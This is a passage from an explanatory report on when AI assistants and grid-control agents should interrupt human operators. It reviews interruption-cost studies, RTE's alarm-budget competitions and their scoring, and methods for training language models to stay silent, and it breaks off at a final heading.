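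In *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2006), 12 people edited videos and documents and planned routes. At chosen breakpoints, a window covered their work and they had to make a decision about some shares, which took about 20 seconds. Each person was interrupted this way 30 times. Three features best predicted the resumption lag: how high the breakpoint was in the structure of the task, how much the person had to remember across it, and how hard the next step was. Together they explained 26% of the variation.

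The researchers also trained a small neural network to label breakpoints as low, medium or high cost. It was right 63% of the time on the original tasks and 53% of the time on two new tasks with 12 different people. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, but always answering "medium" would have been right 53% of the time on the original tasks. On the new tasks, the network rated 5 of the 24 most costly interruptions as low cost.

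The predictions were still useful on average. In the new tasks, people took 0.46 seconds to resume after interruptions that the model had rated low cost, 1.01 seconds after medium ones and 1.70 seconds after high ones. An assistant could save operators about a second per message by choosing better moments. Iqbal and Bailey deliberately left errors out of their measure of cost, so it is unknown whether better timing would also make operators forget less.

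Timing messages to breakpoints between tasks suits work with a fixed order of steps, such as a nuclear plant's alarm procedure. It suits a radar controller's work less well, because new aircraft and radio calls constantly change the order. The controller may also seem to be at a breakpoint, judging by the screen, while still having a deferred task to finish, such as the second half of a climb clearance. To recognise that interrupting then is risky, the assistant would need to know which clearances the controller had left unfinished.

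Detecting breakpoints automatically is harder than marking them in advance. In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007), software found breakpoints reasonably well but often misjudged their size. Even so, people were less frustrated when notifications arrived at breakpoints instead of immediately.

### Other signs that an operator is busy

A controller's radio use is an obvious sign of when not to speak to them. At one facility, Alqahtani found that a standby radio's light flashed almost continuously when a radar controller was busy talking to aircraft. An assistant connected to the radio could use the same signal and pause during a readback without estimating the controller's workload. But a controller who isn't talking may still be busy working out how to separate three aircraft. Alqahtani didn't measure how well radio use predicts how disruptive an interruption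 would be.

Eye and heart measurements can indicate mental effort, but physical signs don't always agree, as the formaldehyde plant trials showed. None of those results shows how long someone would take to resume an interrupted task, or whether they would forget it.

Software can also estimate workload, though in the Halden research it was wrong more than a quarter of the time even at its best. An accurate estimate still may not show how disruptive a message would be. An interruption may do more harm to a grid operator who has little to do but is trying to remember a single important switching instruction than to a busy one who has just finished a job and has nothing in mind.

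Asking operators whether they can be interrupted is itself an interruption. They could instead set a status in advance, as people do in chat programs. But someone dealing with an emergency may forget to change it, and the earlier air traffic experiments showed that people can misjudge which tasks interruptions have harmed.

### WAIT, a status light for controllers

Alqahtani designed the Working Awareness Interruption Tool (WAIT) to help radar controllers decide when to phone a colleague. During site visits, she found that controllers already look for clues about how busy a colleague is. If the same person answers two calls about unrelated matters, that person is probably not very busy. If different people answer, they may have split the work because there is too much for one person. The radar screen shows how many aircraft a colleague has, but not how difficult they are to handle.

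WAIT adds a red, yellow or green light to the controllers' telephone panel to show a colleague's availability, and a way to mark a call as urgent. Alqahtani showed early designs to three current or retired controllers, each with at least ten years' experience. They rejected a version in which controllers would list the topics they were willing to discuss, because it would take too long to manage. They liked the idea of an automatic light but doubted that the number of aircraft was a good basis for it. One suggestion was to compare the number with the sector's capacity limit, and another was to average it over time.

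The controllers also worried that someone could leave the light on red to avoid calls, or label a routine call urgent to get an answer. One said the light should reset itself, because a busy controller would remember to set it but forget to change it back.

In the laboratory test, 12 students without air traffic training each did three ten-minute sessions: one without WAIT, one in which they set the light themselves, and one in which the light changed with the number of aircraft. Two experimenters played the pilots and the other controllers. About once a minute, the software prompted a call to the student. A red light allowed only calls about collisions or storms, yellow also allowed calls about turbulence, and green allowed all calls.

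| Version | Students who found incoming calls no distraction or a minor one |
|---|---|
| Without WAIT | 4 of 12 |
| Light set by the student | 5 of 12 |
| Automatic light | 8 of 12 |

Students also lost the fewest points for collisions and bad weather with the automatic light, and the most without WAIT. Nine of the 12 preferred the automatic light to setting their own. Only five deliberately used the manual light to tell others how available they were. The scoring may have discouraged this, because students earned the most points for staying on green and the fewest for red.

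This is encouraging but weak evidence. The sample was tiny, and the average penalty was almost twice as high in the students' second session as in their first or third, so the scores varied a lot for reasons unrelated to the tool. WAIT also blocked the less important calls instead of delaying them, so the students may have done better because they got fewer calls rather than better-timed ones. The test didn't separate the effect of the light from that of the urgency label.

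An assistant could use more information than WAIT shows. Alqahtani describes an experiment by Dabbish and Kraut in which both a simple status display and a live view of a colleague's work helped people time their interruptions. The live view also made them perform worse, probably because it took effort to interpret. Software can follow a live view of the sector without taking up anyone's attention.

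### Putting a value on a disaster

The rule is hardest to apply to the most important messages. If preventing a collision is worth a million times as much as avoiding an interruption, the assistant should speak whenever there is more than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing one, so it would talk almost constantly. If the designer chose a ratio of 100,000 instead, the threshold would rise to one in 100,000, and there is no obvious way to decide which ratio is right.

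Part of the problem is counting the disasters an interruption might prevent but not those it might cause. In an earlier invented example, one message in 1,000 made a controller forget a task. If one in 100 of those lapses led to a collision, one message in 100,000 would cause a collision. On safety grounds alone, a warning would then need more than a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a collision to be worth sending. The assistant can compare these two probabilities without deciding how bad a collision would be. Simulator trials could help estimate how often controllers forget tasks, but nobody could wait for enough real collisions to check the other probabilities.

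With fixed priority classes, the assistant does not have to weigh each message against the interruption during a shift. Experts could decide in advance that the assistant always speaks about a conflict less than two minutes away, shows a mark for a possible overload within the hour, and logs everything else. Operators can learn these classes and predict what the assistant will do, which would be difficult if the threshold changed every second.

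Classes still depend on someone's judgement of costs and benefits. Horvitz notes that designers or users can set thresholds directly, but that this implies such a judgement. For example, if experts decide an assistant should speak when a problem is 10% likely, they are treating a needed message as worth at least ten times the interruption. Writing down that ratio would let others challenge it.

### Different operators, different timing

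*Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey, describes a study by Rosenthal and colleagues in which some phone users didn't mind interruptions at work while others found them very disruptive. The researchers recommended a separate model for each person. People also differ in how much help they want. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026), Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues gave adults an AI tutor that could offer help unasked, and about a third wanted it to do so more often.

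Personal settings would be easy to add, and LookOut let users choose their own thresholds. But controllers who share a sector may need the same warning, and an operator who wants fewer messages may be the one most likely to miss something. It would be safer to let operators adjust the timing of routine messages while keeping urgent warnings the same for everyone.

The assistant may only need to find a moment that everyone finds acceptable, rather than each person's ideal one. In the group chats that Wang and colleagues studied, participants all chose the same best moment for only 30% of messages, but they all found at least one moment acceptable for 77%. Those people were planning trips or discussing research, so operators on a busy shift might agree less, or find interruptions acceptable for much shorter periods.

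### Too many worthwhile messages

Messages that are each worth sending on their own can still overload the operator together. Suppose ten messages arrive within a few minutes, each with an expected benefit of 12 points. The first has an interruption cost of 10 points, and each recent message adds 5 points to the cost of the next. An assistant that treated every message as the first would send all ten, for a total benefit of 120 points and a total cost of 325. If it updated the cost each time, it would stop after one, because the second message would have a cost of 15 points.

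The same thing can happen when several programs each apply the rule separately, as with the alarms on RTE's many applications. One program therefore needs to control all the messages, or at least keep track of what the others have sent. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011), about software that monitors teams carrying out a plan, suggests raising alert thresholds or postponing some alerts when the user is under stress.

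An assistant can also group messages. Horvitz and colleagues add up the expected benefits of several messages and subtract the cost of one longer alert. Three grid forecasts worth 6 points each wouldn't justify three interruptions costing 10 points each, but they would justify a single summary costing 14. The researchers warn that this can overstate the benefit when messages are related. An operator may learn little more from three alarms caused by the same failed line than from one. Grouping also delays the earlier messages until the last one arrives, so it suits forecasts better than emergencies.

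A simpler safeguard is a rate limit, such as one spoken message every five minutes. Kotalwar and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which programmers preferred an assistant that spoke unasked, but only if its messages were limited and spaced out. A stricter version is an attention budget, in which each message uses up part of a limited allowance.

A minor message may use up the limit just before a serious problem appears. Urgent warnings could be exempt, but then every designer has a reason to call their own warnings urgent. One of the students testing WAIT marked every call as urgent so that the other controllers would answer.

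## What happened when grid agents were given a limited budget of alarms?

In RTE's 2021 competition, each agent had an attention budget for its alarms. The best agent gave useful warnings before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up did so before four of its eight. Both also sent dozens of alarms that were not followed by a blackout. The simulator represented the operator as a number, so no person received the alarms.

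### Running a grid for a week

RTE has held competitions called "Learning to run a power network" since 2019. Entrants submit an agent, a program that controls a simulated grid by itself. Many agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns to favour those that earn a reward. The agents don't hold conversations, but their designers must also decide when an agent should call on an operator.

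The agents that won earlier competitions kept the grid running well, but not well enough for a company to leave them in charge of a real one. In 2021, RTE therefore required agents to also send an alarm when their own actions were unlikely to prevent a blackout, as *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes. The organisers wanted to avoid flooding the operator with alarms, but they also worried that an operator who heard nothing for too long would have lost track of the grid by the time the agent needed help.

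About 100 people took part. The test consisted of 24 week-long scenarios on a grid with 36 substations, and the agents could act every five minutes. They could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions or change the output of power stations, which cost more. An opponent program disconnected one of ten power lines about once a day, for two to eight hours. If a line stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes, it disconnected automatically. A scenario ended in a blackout as soon as any customers lost power.

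### Three alarms in hand

Each alarm used 1 unit of the attention budget. While the agent sent no alarms, the budget grew by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent with less than 1 unit couldn't send an alarm.

At that rate, an agent needed 16 hours to regain one alarm. With a full budget, it could send three alarms in quick succession, but then couldn't send another for 16 hours, whatever happened to the grid. Over a whole week, it could send at most 13. An assistant with the same budget would average less than one alarm per 12-hour shift, compared with eight messages per shift in the earlier example.

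The expected value rule in the previous section sets a penalty for each interruption. A budget does this indirectly, because sending an alarm now risks not having one later. That risk is high when only one alarm is left and low when the budget is full. An agent with 3 units gains nothing by saving them, since the budget can't grow further. Sending a doubtful alarm then hurts the agent only if it needs three more in the next 16 hours, but the operator loses as much time to that alarm as to any other.

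### How an alarm earned points

An alarm counted if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. The organisers thought that an operator with less than 10 minutes couldn't study the problem properly, and that a warning more than an hour ahead was too vague. The agent also had to say which of three areas of the grid was in danger. For a scenario that ended in a blackout, Marot and colleagues give this formula:

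alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

Here m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout. F is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't, so a perfectly timed alarm for the wrong area scored 67. If several alarms fell within the permitted time, only the best one counted.

A blackout with no valid alarm scored −200. A scenario without a blackout scored 100, because the organisers always wanted agents to prevent a blackout if they could. The alarm score then made up 30% of the total and the cost of operating the grid 70%:

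total score = 0.3 × alarm score + 0.7 × operating cost score

Alarms could affect the total score more than their 30% weight suggests, because the alarm score had a wider range than the operating cost score. *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (Marot, 2022) reports that the operating cost score ran from −100 to 100 and the alarm score from −200 to 100. In any one scenario, alarms could therefore change the total by up to 90 points and operating cost by up to 140.

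### Useful warnings and late ones

The two best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each got through 16 of the 24 scenarios without a blackout. Of the eight scenarios each agent failed, seven were the same. The table shows when each agent sent its best alarm before a blackout, with the scores that Marot and colleagues published.

| Time before the blackout | Winner's score | Runner-up's score |
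|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | – | −200 |
| 45 minutes | 56 | 56 |
| 40 minutes | 64 | 64 |
| 35 minutes | 66.7 and 100 | – |
| 20 minutes | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 15 minutes | – | 24 |
| 10 minutes | −200 (three times) | −200 (three times) |

Both agents raised an alarm before every one of their blackouts. Of the seven penalized alarms, six came ten minutes before the blackout, just too late to count, and one came 75 minutes before. Late alarms often followed the loss of a high-voltage line, when the grid collapsed too quickly for the agent to give a longer warning. Ten minutes may well be too short for a grid operator to study a complex problem, but in Zurich even three more minutes would have been very valuable. Another control room would need a different time limit, and the same agents might then score much better or worse.

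Some of the scores don't match the printed formula. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, part of the simulator's software, uses a curve that deducts fewer points for small timing errors. The published scores fit that curve if only one of the nine valid alarms, the one that scored 100, earned full credit for the area. In the code, an alarm that names more than one area can't earn full credit, so an agent couldn't guarantee full credit by naming all three. An operator who trusted the other eight alarms might have looked first at the wrong part of the grid.

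The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day on average and the runner-up 0.78. The winner kept the simulated grid running for about 132 days in total, so it must have sent roughly 83 alarms. If each of its five useful warnings was a single alarm, about 6% of its alarms were useful. For the runner-up, the share was less than 4%. Both shares are lower than that of the invented assistant in an earlier section, which was right in 9% of its messages.

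Some of the other alarms probably pointed to a real danger that the agent then handled by itself. A person might have found a cheaper solution, but in most cases the agent turned out not to need help, so those alarms count as false under the definition used here.

Blackouts were also far more common than on a real grid, because the opponent kept disconnecting lines. The winning agent had one about every 17 days. If it ran a grid that went years without a blackout and sent alarms just as often, almost none of the alarms would be useful.

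### Running out of alarms

The winner kept more of its alarm budget in reserve, averaging 2.5 units compared with 2.2 for the runner-up. It had less than 1 unit only 1.5% of the time. The runner-up was below 1 unit 10% of the time, or almost two and a half hours a day, and couldn't have raised an alarm during those periods.

In one January scenario, the runner-up sent two alarms near the start, while the winner sent one. On the third day, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before a blackout, which was too early to count, and had no budget left for another. It then made a long series of switching changes that took the grid far from its normal layout, and the grid failed. The winner kept the same grid running until about an hour and a half before the end of the week. It still had budget left and sent a valid alarm 20 minutes before the blackout.

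The difference came partly from how each agent decided to send an alarm. The winner used a neural network to predict how switching actions would change the flow on each line. It looked up to four actions ahead, checked the most promising sequences in a simulation, and sent an alarm only if none of them would remove the overload. The runner-up chose from a list of actions that had worked before, but didn't plan ahead. It reacted to overloads and disconnected lines using fixed rules and a trained model that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate, so it used its alarm budget quickly.

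Running out of alarms sometimes made the agents' judgement look better than it was. In two other scenarios, both agents sent their last alarm at about the ideal time, but Marot and colleagues think they would have sent at least one more if they could have.

Each agent had eight failures, so the difference between five valid warnings and four could easily be chance. The budget figures cover more than four months of simulated operation, so they are stronger evidence that the winner used alarms more sparingly.

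### Why alarm rules worked better for an agent that did nothing

Marot and colleagues also tested two simple alarm rules on agents of their own. One agent was passive and never changed anything on the grid. The other was active and chose its actions by simulating many possible ones. Both eventually had a blackout in all 24 test scenarios, so each rule had 24 chances to give a valid warning.

| When the rule sent an alarm | Passive agent | Active agent |
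|---|---|---|
| A line was out of service and there was an overload | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| As above, or losing one more line would cause a serious overload | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The first rule suited the passive agent because an unresolved overload usually ends in a blackout. An active agent can often remove the overload, but the rule sent an alarm anyway, and these needless alarms used up budget that the agent needed later. When the active agent failed, it was often for complicated reasons that a check for overloads didn't detect.

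Both agents could also fail suddenly after losing a line, which left no time for a valid warning. The second rule therefore simulated the loss of each vulnerable line in advance, much as real grid operators test for possible failures. It also waited a set time between alarms of this kind. The rule helped the passive agent a great deal and the active one only a little.

The rules are based on the state of the grid, but whether an active agent needs help also depends on what it can fix. The winning agent accounted for this by searching for a solution before sending an alarm. If an engineer improves an agent but keeps its old alarm rules, it will send more needless alarms, because problems it can now solve will still trigger them. The remaining failures will also tend to be the hardest to predict. Marot and colleagues concluded that fixed rules weren't enough and suggested training a model to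 decide when to send an alarm.

### The operator in the simulator

The competition tested whether programs could ration their alarms, but it couldn't show whether people would trust those programs or benefit from the warnings. An alarm had no effect on the simulated grid, and no one used the 35 minutes to study the problem or try to prevent the blackout. We therefore don't know whether a valid warning would have prevented it.

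The budget is also a very simple model of attention. It recovers at the same speed on a quiet night as in a storm, and an alarm uses 1 unit even if it arrives while the operator is trying to remember a switching instruction.

The simulator also deducted the same amount from the budget whether or not an alarm was relevant. In the theory behind the competition, relevant warnings strengthen the operator's relationship with the agent and irrelevant ones weaken it. Deducting more for alarms that turned out to be needless would have been closer to that theory.

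A more serious gap in the scoring was that a scenario without a blackout earned the full 100 points however many alarms the agent sent. The best agents therefore lost no points for needless alarms in 16 of the 24 scenarios. The budget limited these alarms, but without a blackout, an agent that used its whole budget scored the same as one that never disturbed the operator. The competition thus rewarded agents much more for saving an alarm for the right moment than for leaving operators alone.

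In a real control room, an empty budget would be a fourth possible reason for an assistant's silence, after the three described earlier. The operator should therefore be able to see how much of the budget is left, and urgent warnings would still need to be exempt from it.

Marot and colleagues go too far when they argue that the results validate their way of modelling trust, because the test involved no people. But they acknowledge that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet, since both chose the time and area of their alarms poorly and took too little account of the budget.

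### Later competitions put a price on needless alerts

The 2022 competition concentrated on renewable energy, and *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) mentions no alarm task in its account of it. Warnings returned in 2023 in a different form, on a larger grid with 118 substations. Agents had to send an alert if they might be unable to cope with a line failure in the next hour, according to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, a company that entered the competition.

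The agent only had to judge which failures it couldn't handle. It no longer had to predict when a blackout would happen, which was often impossible because the opponent disconnected lines at random. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the default rewards for training an agent to make that judgment. The simulator checks the agent's alerts each time the opponent disconnects a line.

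| Before the line failed | No blackout within an hour | Blackout within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had sent an alert | −1 | 2 |
| The agent had sent no alert | 1 | −10 |

An agent now loses points for a needless alert. If p is the probability that losing the line would cause a blackout, an alert scores 2p − (1 − p) on average, and silence scores −10p + (1 − p). The alert is better when p is above 1/7, or about 14%. The designers may not have intended that threshold, but it follows from their numbers. Grid operators could say whether they would want to hear about a risk of that size. The rules for training an agent can differ from those for ranking the entrants, so the threshold in the competition may have been different.

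This reward also does little to discourage needless alerts. An alert about a line that never fails doesn't affect the agent's score, and the code for the reward doesn't use an attention budget. An agent could keep alerts on for several lines all day and lose points for them only when one of those lines failed. That might be acceptable for a quiet display of the grid's weak points, which the operator could check when convenient, but spoken alerts would interrupt the operator far too often.

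Alerts made up 25% of the final score in 2023, according to RTE (2023), with 60% for operating cost and 15% for the use of renewable energy. They decided the order at the top of Artelys' table:

| Entrant | Operating cost | Renewable energy | Alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 | 64.96 |
| Second | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 | 64.11 |
| Third | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 60.82 |

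The second agent ran the grid slightly better and wasted less renewable energy, but it was worse at recognising which failures it couldn't handle. The table was published by Artelys, which ranks first in it, but van der Sar and colleagues list Artelys second in 2023, so the official ranking may have differed. Artelys doesn't report how many alerts its agent sent. It says designing the interface between agents and operators is probably the most important work still to do.

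### AI4REALNET brings people back in

AI4REALNET, a European research project running from October 2023 to March 2027, is developing AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. RTE is a partner, and the project uses the InteractiveAI platform described earlier as its operator interface. The project also reuses the 36-substation grid from the 2021 competition, according to AI4REALNET's *grid2op-scenario*.

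Researchers with funding from the project have followed up the suggestion that a trained model should predict when an agent will fail. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) analysed failures of three grid agents, using about 40,000 data points. The failures fell into five groups with different causes, and the researchers trained several kinds of model to predict them. Such a model could replace the simple overload rules, but someone would still have to decide how likely a failure must be to trigger an alarm.

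The project's grid assistant, AINETUS, is open source. Bessa (2026), who coordinates the project, lists failure prediction and uncertainty estimates among the assistant's alarm functions in the February slides *AINETUS*. The interface notifies operators of risks and suggests actions. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, one planned use is to alert the operator when gaps in the data prevent the software from running the grid alone.

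The most important change is in the testing. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official summary for the year to September 2025, describes 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios. The project plans to measure people's workload, trust and experience as they use the assistant, which the 2021 competition had to leave out. The summary gives no results from those tests.

Neither the summary nor Bessa's slides mention an attention budget. A budget would be useful in these tests because researchers could give operators the same agent with one, three or ten alarms available and compare the results.

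## How are language models trained to stay silent?

Developers make silence one of the model's possible outputs, then train the model on examples of when to choose it. In one test on videos, an assistant's needless messages fell from 0.70 to 0.04 a minute after researchers trained a small model to decide only when the assistant should speak. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and use external rules to control when it speaks. The studies in this section use group chats, household tasks and scripted speech rather than control rooms.

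### Why chat training favours a reply

Developers usually turn a language model into a chat assistant in two steps. The model first trains on example conversations in which every user message gets a reply. It then writes several replies to the same message, people or another model rate them, and further training makes replies like the better-rated ones more likely. These replies are rarely blank, so the model gets almost no practice at staying silent.

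This suits a reactive assistant, but a proactive one may run the model every few seconds, and most of the time it should output nothing. Telling the model to speak only when it's useful doesn't solve the problem, since the models Wang and colleagues prompted this way sent nearly half their messages too early. Chat training is a plausible cause, but none of these studies compared the same model before and after it. Predicting where a conversation will go is also hard in itself.

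### A label for every turn

A developer can teach silence directly by stopping a recorded conversation at each turn and labeling that point "speak" or "silent". The developer then trains the model to take the conversation up to that point and produce either a message or a special marker that means silence. Wang and colleagues list DiscussLLM (2025) and When2Speak (2026) among the datasets of this kind. These datasets often use synthetic conversations and typically allow only one correct moment for each message.

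The silence marker also lets designers adjust how quiet the assistant is. ProAssist, a video assistant tested by Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) in *FLUID*, calculates the marker's probability twice a second. In their tests, it spoke only when that probability was 20% or lower. Reducing the limit to 10% would make it quieter without retraining.

Labelling is harder when people have a problem but are already solving it. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 3,244 turns, half labelled for silence. Most came from GitHub software discussions and recorded meetings, and 800 came from synthetic conversations. Language models proposed the labels for the real conversations, and two doctoral students reviewed the doubtful cases. Even when a group had forgotten a constraint or was arguing in circles, the right label was silence if the group was already dealing with the problem.

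ProACT is a set of instructions for existing models and involves no extra training. The model looks for a breakdown in the group's work, decides whether a message would help, and writes one only if it would. GPT-5.4 with these instructions replied on 39.3% of the turns labelled for silence. An ordinary chat version replied on all of them, but the researchers had set it up to reply every time, so this isn't evidence about chat training.

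ProACT also stayed silent on about 28% of the turns labelled as needing a message. Another language model, used as a judge, rated 83.5% of those silences acceptable, often because people in the group were already answering each other. But it also rated 65.2% of the chat version's replies acceptable on turns labelled for silence, so its judgments of when to speak evidently often differed from the labels.

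If two operators in a grid control room were already discussing an overload, that would count as a silent turn for the assistant. The assistant could recognise this only if it had access to their conversation or on-screen activity.

### Asking the people who were there

People who took part in a conversation can judge when they would have wanted a message. For PITCH, the test set behind the result on early messages, Wang and colleagues had 89 people hold 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four. The participants then wrote 384 factual messages that an assistant could usefully have added. For each message, members of the group marked the best moment and the earliest and latest acceptable moments, or said it should not appear. They made 1,091 judgments in total.

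The table shows how often a chosen moment matched the judgment of at least one participant.

| Who chose the moment, and what they could see | Someone's best moment | Acceptable to someone |
|---|---|---|
| Models, conversation so far | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, five turns ahead as well | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| People from outside the group, conversation so far | 23.7% | 53.7% |

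Models were much better at finding a good moment to speak in hindsight than at recognising one as it arrived, so a developer who tested an assistant on complete recordings would greatly overestimate its ability. Much of the difficulty lies in the task itself, since outsiders working live did only slightly better than the models.

Wang and colleagues used these judgments to test models and didn't train any. A model trained on them would learn little about when to withhold a message permanently. The participants had written the messages to be useful, so only 44 of the 1,091 judgments were that a message should never appear. An assistant in a control room also has to learn to withhold messages that are wrong or pointless.

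### A separate model for timing

A large model may be too slow or expensive to run several times a second. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAgent, a system in which a small timing model watches a video stream and outputs only "silence" or "response". A larger model follows the same stream and writes a message when the timing model triggers it. Because the larger model has already processed the scene, its first words appear in about 1.1 seconds.

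To train the timing model, the researchers converted 20,258 videos into 224,268 sequences containing about two million decisions. Their software used each whole video to find early signs of what was about to happen, but the timing model saw only the part before each decision. Some sequences called for silence throughout. The researchers left out periods when they didn't know whether a message was appropriate.

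The system was tested both when it was told what kind of help to give and when it had only a general role and had to work out what mattered. The F1 score in the table combines the share of sent messages that were right with the share of needed messages that the system sent, so it is high only when both are high.

| System | F1, known objective | Needless messages a minute | F1, general role | Needless messages a minute |
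|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 32.4% | 2.49 | 25.7% | 1.32 |
| LiveStar | 34.2% | 9.71 | 32.0% | 7.65 |
| Dispider | 10.2% | 0.90 | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| ProAgent, timing model untrained | 30.5% | 0.70 | 28.7% | 0.62 |
| ProAgent, timing model trained | 42.4% | 0.04 | 33.5% | 0.18 |

The two ProAgent rows are the most informative because the same model wrote the messages in both. Training the timing model reduced needless messages and improved F1. Dispider sent the fewest needless messages in the general role, but its F1 was only 1.1%, so it was hardly ever useful.

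A control room assistant would need the general role, since nobody can list every fault in advance. At 0.18 needless messages a minute, it would send about 130 in a 12-hour shift. Even at 0.04 a minute, it would send about 29. The rate might be lower on a quiet night, when less happens than in a test video, but it would have to fall a lot before operators tolerated it.

### Learning from the consequences of an interruption

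A developer can also train a model with reinforcement learning, scoring it on what happens after it speaks. The score rewards useful messages and penalises needless ones, as RTE's did for grid alerts. According to Yang and colleagues, MMDuet2 (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a video model to choose between responding and staying silent over several turns.

*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) describes a related method, HandRaiser, which first works out the consequences of interrupting and then turns them into yes-or-no labels. The models in this study interrupted other models, not people. In one task, a model described a secret word and another guessed it. In others, models scheduled meetings or debated exam questions. The speaker sent its message in pieces of 16 tokens (fragments of text), and the listener could interrupt after each piece.

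Models that had only been told they could interrupt did so too early. In the scheduling task, they cut in after the first piece 87.6% of the time, although a typical message had about four pieces. They missed information and had to ask for it, so the average conversation grew from 11.5 messages to 15. In the guessing game, GPT-4o usually rated its understanding as good or full even when its guess was wrong.

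To train HandRaiser, the researchers simulated the rest of the conversation from each possible interruption point. They labelled an interruption as good if:

total tokens with the interruption < total tokens without it, and task success was no lower

They then trained Llama models to predict these labels. The results for the smaller one in the guessing game were:

| Listener | Words guessed | Tokens used |
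|---|---|---|
| Never interrupts | 74.3% | 346 |
| Prompted to interrupt | 50.0% | 461 |
| Trained with HandRaiser | 74.3% | 262 |

Across the three tasks, conversations with HandRaiser used 32.2% fewer tokens than conversations without interruptions. But asking the speakers to be concise achieved most of that reduction, and HandRaiser used only 5% to 8% fewer tokens than the concise speakers. An engineer building a control room assistant should probably try asking for shorter messages before training a model to time them.

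The same method could penalize a model for an operator's lost time and forgotten tasks instead of for tokens. That would require a realistic simulation of how operators react to interruptions, and almost no data exist to build one. A penalty based only on length could teach an assistant to interrupt an operator more often with shorter messages. Something similar happened when all three scheduling models could interrupt one another. Tokens per round fell from 103 to 64, but the number of rounds rose from about 13 to 20.

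### Dropping messages that have gone stale

A message that is right when the assistant prepares it can be useless a few seconds later. The FLUID agent, which guides people through tasks such as making coffee and watches through a camera that the user wears, handles this with rules. Its language model received no extra training in when to stay silent.

If a user picks up a fork when the recipe calls for a knife, the agent prepares a correction only after two consecutive checks find a significant mistake. If the user reaches for the knife before the correction plays, the agent deletes the correction. It also keeps a record so that it doesn't mention the same evidence twice during a step.

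If the user asks a question while the agent is talking, the agent stops and holds its other unprompted messages until the user has finished. It then drops any messages about a step the user has already left. A grid assistant could likewise drop an overload warning when a new forecast showed no problem, but it should keep the warning in its log.

Zhao and colleagues compared these rules with a version that asked the same model every two seconds whether to speak. These are the results for unprompted messages in one of their two sets of recordings:

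| | With FLUID's rules | Asked every two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a minute | 1.32 | 14.83 |
| Right and on time | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Exact repeats of earlier messages | 9.5% | 61.9% |
| Timely help, out of 1 | 0.046 | 0.119 |

The rules prevented most of the chatter, but also more than half of the timely help. Even with the rules, about 13 in 14 messages were wrong or badly timed. Human instructors scored over 0.88 for timely help. In a control room, this agent would be too talkative and too likely to miss a problem.

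The score for timely help is useful in itself, because a developer could turn it into a reward for training. Let a be the time of the first sign that a message may be needed, e the time when the evidence is clear, and l the latest time when the message is useful. A correct unprompted message at time t scores:

before e: 1 − 0.7 × ((e − t) / (e − a))²

from e to l: √cos(90° × (t − e) / (l − e))

Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve that scores a message by its timing, using three researchers' ratings of when to deliver 79 remarks by instructors. If the first sign comes at 0 seconds, the evidence is clear at 10 and the message is useless after 30, a message scores 0.83 at 5 seconds, 0.84 at 20 and 0.40 at 28. A warning about converging aircraft would need a much harsher penalty for lateness.

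### Speech models that give way but seldom interrupt

A spoken assistant has to stop when an operator starts talking, and sometimes has to interrupt the operator. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested these skills in full-duplex speech models. Its full set of 4,691 short tests covers eight kinds of behaviour, and a little over half come from real recordings.

The ten models given the interruption tests stopped speaking in 94.7% to 100% of cases when the user cut in, but the tests had no time limit for stopping. The four commercial models typically took 1.6 to 2.4 seconds to stop, and one open model took 5.2 seconds. An assistant that keeps talking for two seconds could drown out the altitude in a pilot's readback.

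The models did far worse when they needed to interrupt. In 400 scripted scenarios, the user was struggling or about to do something dangerous, such as typing an address into a GPS while driving. The commercial models interrupted between 0% and 8.8% of the time. GPT-Realtime-2.1 interrupted in 12 of the safety scenarios, Qwen3.5-Omni in one, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice in none.

These four models had 1,600 chances between them to interrupt, but only about ten led to an interruption that addressed the problem. Moshi, an open model, interrupted 67.5% of the time, but none of its interruptions addressed the problem.

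The test may underestimate short warnings because it counted anything of three words or fewer as a brief acknowledgement, like "mhm". A warning such as "Stop, traffic!" would have failed. The models also ran with their standard settings, and clearer instructions about when to interrupt might have helped.

An assistant also shouldn't answer speech meant for a pilot or a colleague. When users briefly spoke to someone else, GPT-Realtime-2.1 stayed silent 95% of the time, but Qwen3.5-Omni only 48%.

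Dong and colleagues also found that training for one behaviour improved mainly that behaviour. For example, a model trained to make brief acknowledgements did so in 31% of the relevant tests, while no other model exceeded 6.2%. Developers will probably have to train an assistant separately for yielding, ignoring other people's conversations and interrupting in an emergency.

### Why 99% accuracy can be useless

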